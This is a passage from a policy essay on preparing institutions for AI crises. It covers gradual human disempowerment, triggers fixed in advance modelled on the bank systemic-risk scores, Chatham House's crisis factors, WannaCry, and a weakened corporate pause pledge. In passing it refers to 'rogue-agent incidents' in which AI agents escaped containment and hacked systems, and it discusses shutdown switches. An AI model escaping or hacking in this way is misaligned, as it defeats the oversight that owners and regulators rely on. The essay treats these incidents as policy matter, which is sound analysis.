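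The incidents may instead draw attention away from gradual disempowerment. Legislators have limited time, and the caucus describes its subject as catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. If companies learned to contain their agents, members might conclude that they had dealt with the dangers of AI, the "false sense of closure" that Boin and colleagues describe. Containment could even speed up disempowerment by making owners more willing to trust their agents.

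The bills as they stand in early December fit the pessimistic reading better. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If a company offers these systems to others, they must also have earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. The act would not cover a cheap program that rejects benefit claims. A power to shut systems down is also of little use when the owner wants the system to run.

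But the texts are unfinished, and which of the two readings proves right may depend on how Congress defines an incident. If companies had to report only escapes and hacks, officials would know no more than they do now about decisions passing from people to machines. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that senators from both parties can accept a wider definition, though the bill had been waiting for a vote since before the break-in.

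## Preparing reforms and alarms before a crisis

Before the rogue-agent incidents, lawmakers had already drafted several of the AI bills they debated in the autumn of 2026, much as Treasury officials had sketched the bank rescue before the panic of 2008. People who worry about AI can therefore write reforms before a crisis and decide in advance what will count as an alarm. Preparing the alarm matters more for gradual disempowerment, because a slow loss of influence may never look like an emergency.

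### Chatham House's four factors

Wilkinson and colleagues compared the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and Covid-19 for Chatham House, and they think binding international rules for AI are close to impossible for now. The United States and China each want to stay ahead, smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want to restrict it, and international bodies can enforce very little. A crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction worse for states than cooperation. Their examples of such crises include AI failures that freeze financial markets and autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response.

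They find that four factors shape what a crisis leaves behind, and they recommend ways to strengthen each one:

| Factor | What it means | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat | Joint investigations of the cause, and exercises in which officials practise handling a crisis |
| Legitimate authority | Whether somebody has an accepted right to decide quickly | Crisis duties for the government institutes that test AI models, and emergency powers with conditions set in advance |
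| Existing pathways | Whether laws and forums can turn a decision into action | Draft treaties, private channels between governments, and better information from companies |
| Aligned incentives | Whether enough governments and firms gain by keeping the reform | Help for poorer countries, and crisis protocols that hold even between competitors |

They also want developers to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems, and allied governments to form teams of experts who can respond across borders.

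Wilkinson and colleagues want AI treaties drafted with a fixed core and optional parts that negotiators can match to the crisis. The ozone agreements offer a precedent for having a draft ready. An American-led amendment to phase down HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, was ready years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. The draft had to wait until governments' interests aligned, and no disaster caused them to align. The case is therefore better evidence that a ready text is useful than that a crisis speeds up agreement.

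Their advice on drafting is also risky. To make early agreement easier, they would leave hard questions, such as enforcement and who bears the costs, until governments bring the treaty into force. WHO's member states similarly left the sharing of pathogens and vaccines to an annex, and countries still cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement.

### What WannaCry shows about preparation

The WannaCry program encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded payment in bitcoin. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in its software two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed the fix. More than a third of the health service's trusts found files encrypted, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, and others switched off their systems because central advice came too late. The new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the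 response with private firms, largely through informal contacts. On the evening of the attack, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain.

Wilkinson and colleagues credit Britain's later reforms partly to the crisis being limited enough for experts to handle without top-level political negotiations. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but no institution had the jurisdiction to go further.

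Although the WannaCry case is encouraging, it also shows that having a remedy ready is not enough. Microsoft had a patch, but nobody made sure that hospitals installed it. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that responses to narrow technical crises are easier to coordinate than responses to broad disruption. This suggests that a similar response to gradual disempowerment would be harder, since no single agency covers loans, benefits, policing and culture. WannaCry also harmed nearly everyone it affected, whereas firms that replace people with AI often gain.

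### A team on call

Three years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote, Jan Kulveit argued for crisis readiness in two posts with Gavin Leech, who appears as "technicalities" on the forum LessWrong. The first, *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and technicalities, 2022), suggested that some short periods will influence the long-term future far more than others, and that many of these will look like crises at the time. Covid-19 had made once unthinkable policies possible, such as closed borders and unconditional payments to much of the population. To use such an opening, people needed a proposal ready, a team able to advise and the right contacts.

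The companion post, *Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022), drew on their experience of running a research group that advised legislators during the pandemic. They proposed a reserve of 30 to 50 people who could drop their other work at two days' notice. An organisation with money and legal standing would be inactive between emergencies, except for exercises of one to two weeks every year. By October 2022 the project had seed funding and 50 candidates.

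Kulveit and Leech expected the lessons of Covid-19 to apply to crises that unfold over weeks or years, leave governments something to do, are at least partly visible and engage the public. Gradual disempowerment may fail the last two conditions. One reader of *Hinges and crises* doubted that even a breakthrough in AI would be visible, since outsiders would see only researchers writing code. Kulveit and Leech also wanted an observer to activate the on-call team once events passed a "clearly specified risk threshold". Case counts can supply such a threshold in an epidemic, but somebody would have to construct one for a gradual loss of influence.

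### How a score turns slow growth into a dated event

A trigger fixed in advance is a rule that requires a particular action once a measured quantity passes a set value. Such triggers are useful for slow changes because they determine when someone must act, even if nothing looks different that day. Nobody first has to persuade parliament that there is a crisis.

Regulators built a trigger of this kind after 2008. In November 2011 they named a first group of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, as the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) recounts. Supervisors now score large banks every year in five categories: size, business across borders, ties to other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, and complexity. In each category a bank gets 100 points for every 1% it holds of the total for all the banks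 in the sample, and its score is the average of the five. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* sets out how much extra capital each score requires, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk:

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Suppose a bank accounts for 2% of the total for size, 3% for cross-border business, 2.5% for ties to other firms, 9% for services and 1.5% for complexity. Each 1% counts as 100 points, but the rules cap services at 500, so the bank's score is (200 + 300 + 250 + 500 + 150) / 5 = 280. It therefore needs extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If its share of complexity grew to 4%, its score would reach 330 and the requirement would rise to 2%. With €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, the bank would need another €5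 billion of capital.

BNP Paribas crossed this line in November 2026, though it had suffered no scandal or panic. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the bank's capital buffer requirement will rise from 1.5% to 2%. According to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), this year's scores changed mostly because the banks' activities changed. Regulators also try to keep the top level empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

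Even this trigger takes two years to have an effect. The 2026 list uses figures from the end of 2025, and the higher requirement applies from January 2028. In the earlier illustration of falling response capacity, a delay of 22 months was slightly too long.

### Alarms for a loss of human influence

Most existing triggers for action on AI concern dangerous abilities or sudden incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest international "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and protocols agreed beforehand that would take effect if a line were crossed. They also recommend emergency powers that would start automatically under defined conditions. None of these triggers would detect a country gradually ceasing to need its people.

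*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) offers a proposal closer to the problem. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached a set fraction of the world's output. This would spread the money without changing who has influence. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking, among other things, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Lawmakers would still have to decide what action that measurement should trigger.

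The following triggers, with invented values, show what such a law might contain:

| Measure | Possible trigger | Possible consequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | 3 points below its value when the law passed | Higher taxes on income from AI | Falls for other reasons too |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 5 points below its value when the law passed | An independent review of whether the state still answers to its citizens | The government can change it by altering tax rates |
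| Share of benefit decisions that no person reviews | More than half in any agency | No further automation until the agency has enough staff to hear appeals | Officials may count a click as a review |

Governments already publish the first two figures or the data needed to calculate them. The third would require new records, because public registers of government algorithms generally list systems but not how many decisions each one makes.

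The starting value should be fixed, because a test that compared ministries with one another would detect nothing if all of them automated at the same pace. The bank scores are relative in this way, which makes sense when the aim is to find the riskiest banks, but no score would change if every bank doubled in size. According to the Basel Committee, the sample's total exposures grew from about €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. Part of that growth is inflation. A bank with 2% of the total scored 200 points for size at both dates, although its exposures had grown from €1.3 trillion to €2.2 trillion.

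Lawmakers would also have to choose how much happens automatically. A trigger that only forces a vote is easier to pass, but the vote can fail, as the extension of the American child tax credit did in 2021. The bank scores raise the requirement without a vote.

### Thresholds that people game or rewrite

Anyone who would lose by passing a threshold has a reason to stay just below it. The banks' scores depend on year-end figures that the banks report and national authorities check. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead, because some banks appeared to shrink their activities in December. An agency that wanted to automate could likewise keep one official who approved a thousand machine decisions a day. Auditors could counter this by sampling cases and checking how long reviewers spent on each and whether they ever overruled the machine.

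People can also change a threshold, sometimes with good reason. In 2013 the Basel Committee introduced the cap on services because that category was affecting banks' scores more than it had intended. Asia Today's *5대 금융지주·은행, 내년에도 ‘중요 금융사’ 지정…추가자본 1% 유지* (2026) reports that two state-backed banks scored above the threshold for South Korea's own list of important banks in 2026 but were left off, partly because the law provides for the government to cover their losses. Congress had less reason to raise the American threshold for strict supervision in 2018, five years before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Basel Committee (2014) explains that when regulators propose to adjust an individual bank's score, the Committee and the Financial Stability Board scrutinise the change. Outside review makes bad changes harder to hide, though it does not prevent them.

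Anthropic's pledge to pause had much weaker protection. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The policy had some effect, including stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

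The change fits Tan's model of rivals who keep racing despite a shared danger. It suggests that a trigger needs to bind all competitors at once, as the score does for large banks. Under American law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a bank company joins the list if its score "equals or exceeds 130 basis points", whatever its rivals do. A legal threshold is also harder to undo than a company's promise. It can still drift, so somebody would have to check every few years that it measured what it was meant to measure.

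### Better-funded lobbies and the gamble of waiting

Companies can also prepare for a crisis, and they have more money to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. In the United States, a post by gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. The same post advises advocates to write proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and to get to know congressional staff years before they need them. But in its three historical cases, the successful text came from people inside government, so the post offers little evidence that outsiders can do the same.

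Agreeing on a trigger in calm times avoids a rushed bargain that favors whichever side has a draft most nearly ready. Some companies might accept a trigger because they do not expect to set it off. But lobbyists also benefit from calm, as the years of rule-making after the Dodd-Frank Act showed, and companies that do expect to set off the trigger will fight it. Reformers may therefore do better to use a visible crisis to set up an alarm for the gradual loss of human influence, which people cannot see. A law passed after the rogue-agent incidents could require companies and agencies to report how many decisions their AI systems make, as well as any escapes and hacks.

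Waiting for a crisis is a gamble even for people who prepare. An earlier illustration put the chance of reform after a grave event at 65% with good preparation. If there is a 50% chance that such an event comes while institutions can still act, the overall chance of reform is about 33%, and better preparation cannot raise it above 50%. If reform doesn't come in time, there may not be another opportunity, because the harm includes losing the means to undo it. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree on rules before a crisis. A trigger written into law improves the odds because it does not depend on an event that frightens the public, but legislators have to pass it first.

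### What engineers can do for institutions

Triggers fixed in advance let a legislature make a decision while it still can and have it take effect later. They weaken the case for putting nearly all the effort into technical remedies, which would make sense if institutions could act only after a disaster. Technical work is still needed, because a threshold works only if the records used to check it are reliable. Developers can build systems that log each decision and who reviewed it, and that can be stopped without stopping the service they run. Neither feature would prevent a ministry from handing its decisions over to AI, but both would help lawmakers notice and reverse the handover.

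Public buyers could require both features now through ordinary purchasing contracts. They would also have to keep enough trained staff to take over, because records of automated decisions are of little use to an office where nobody still knows how to make those decisions.
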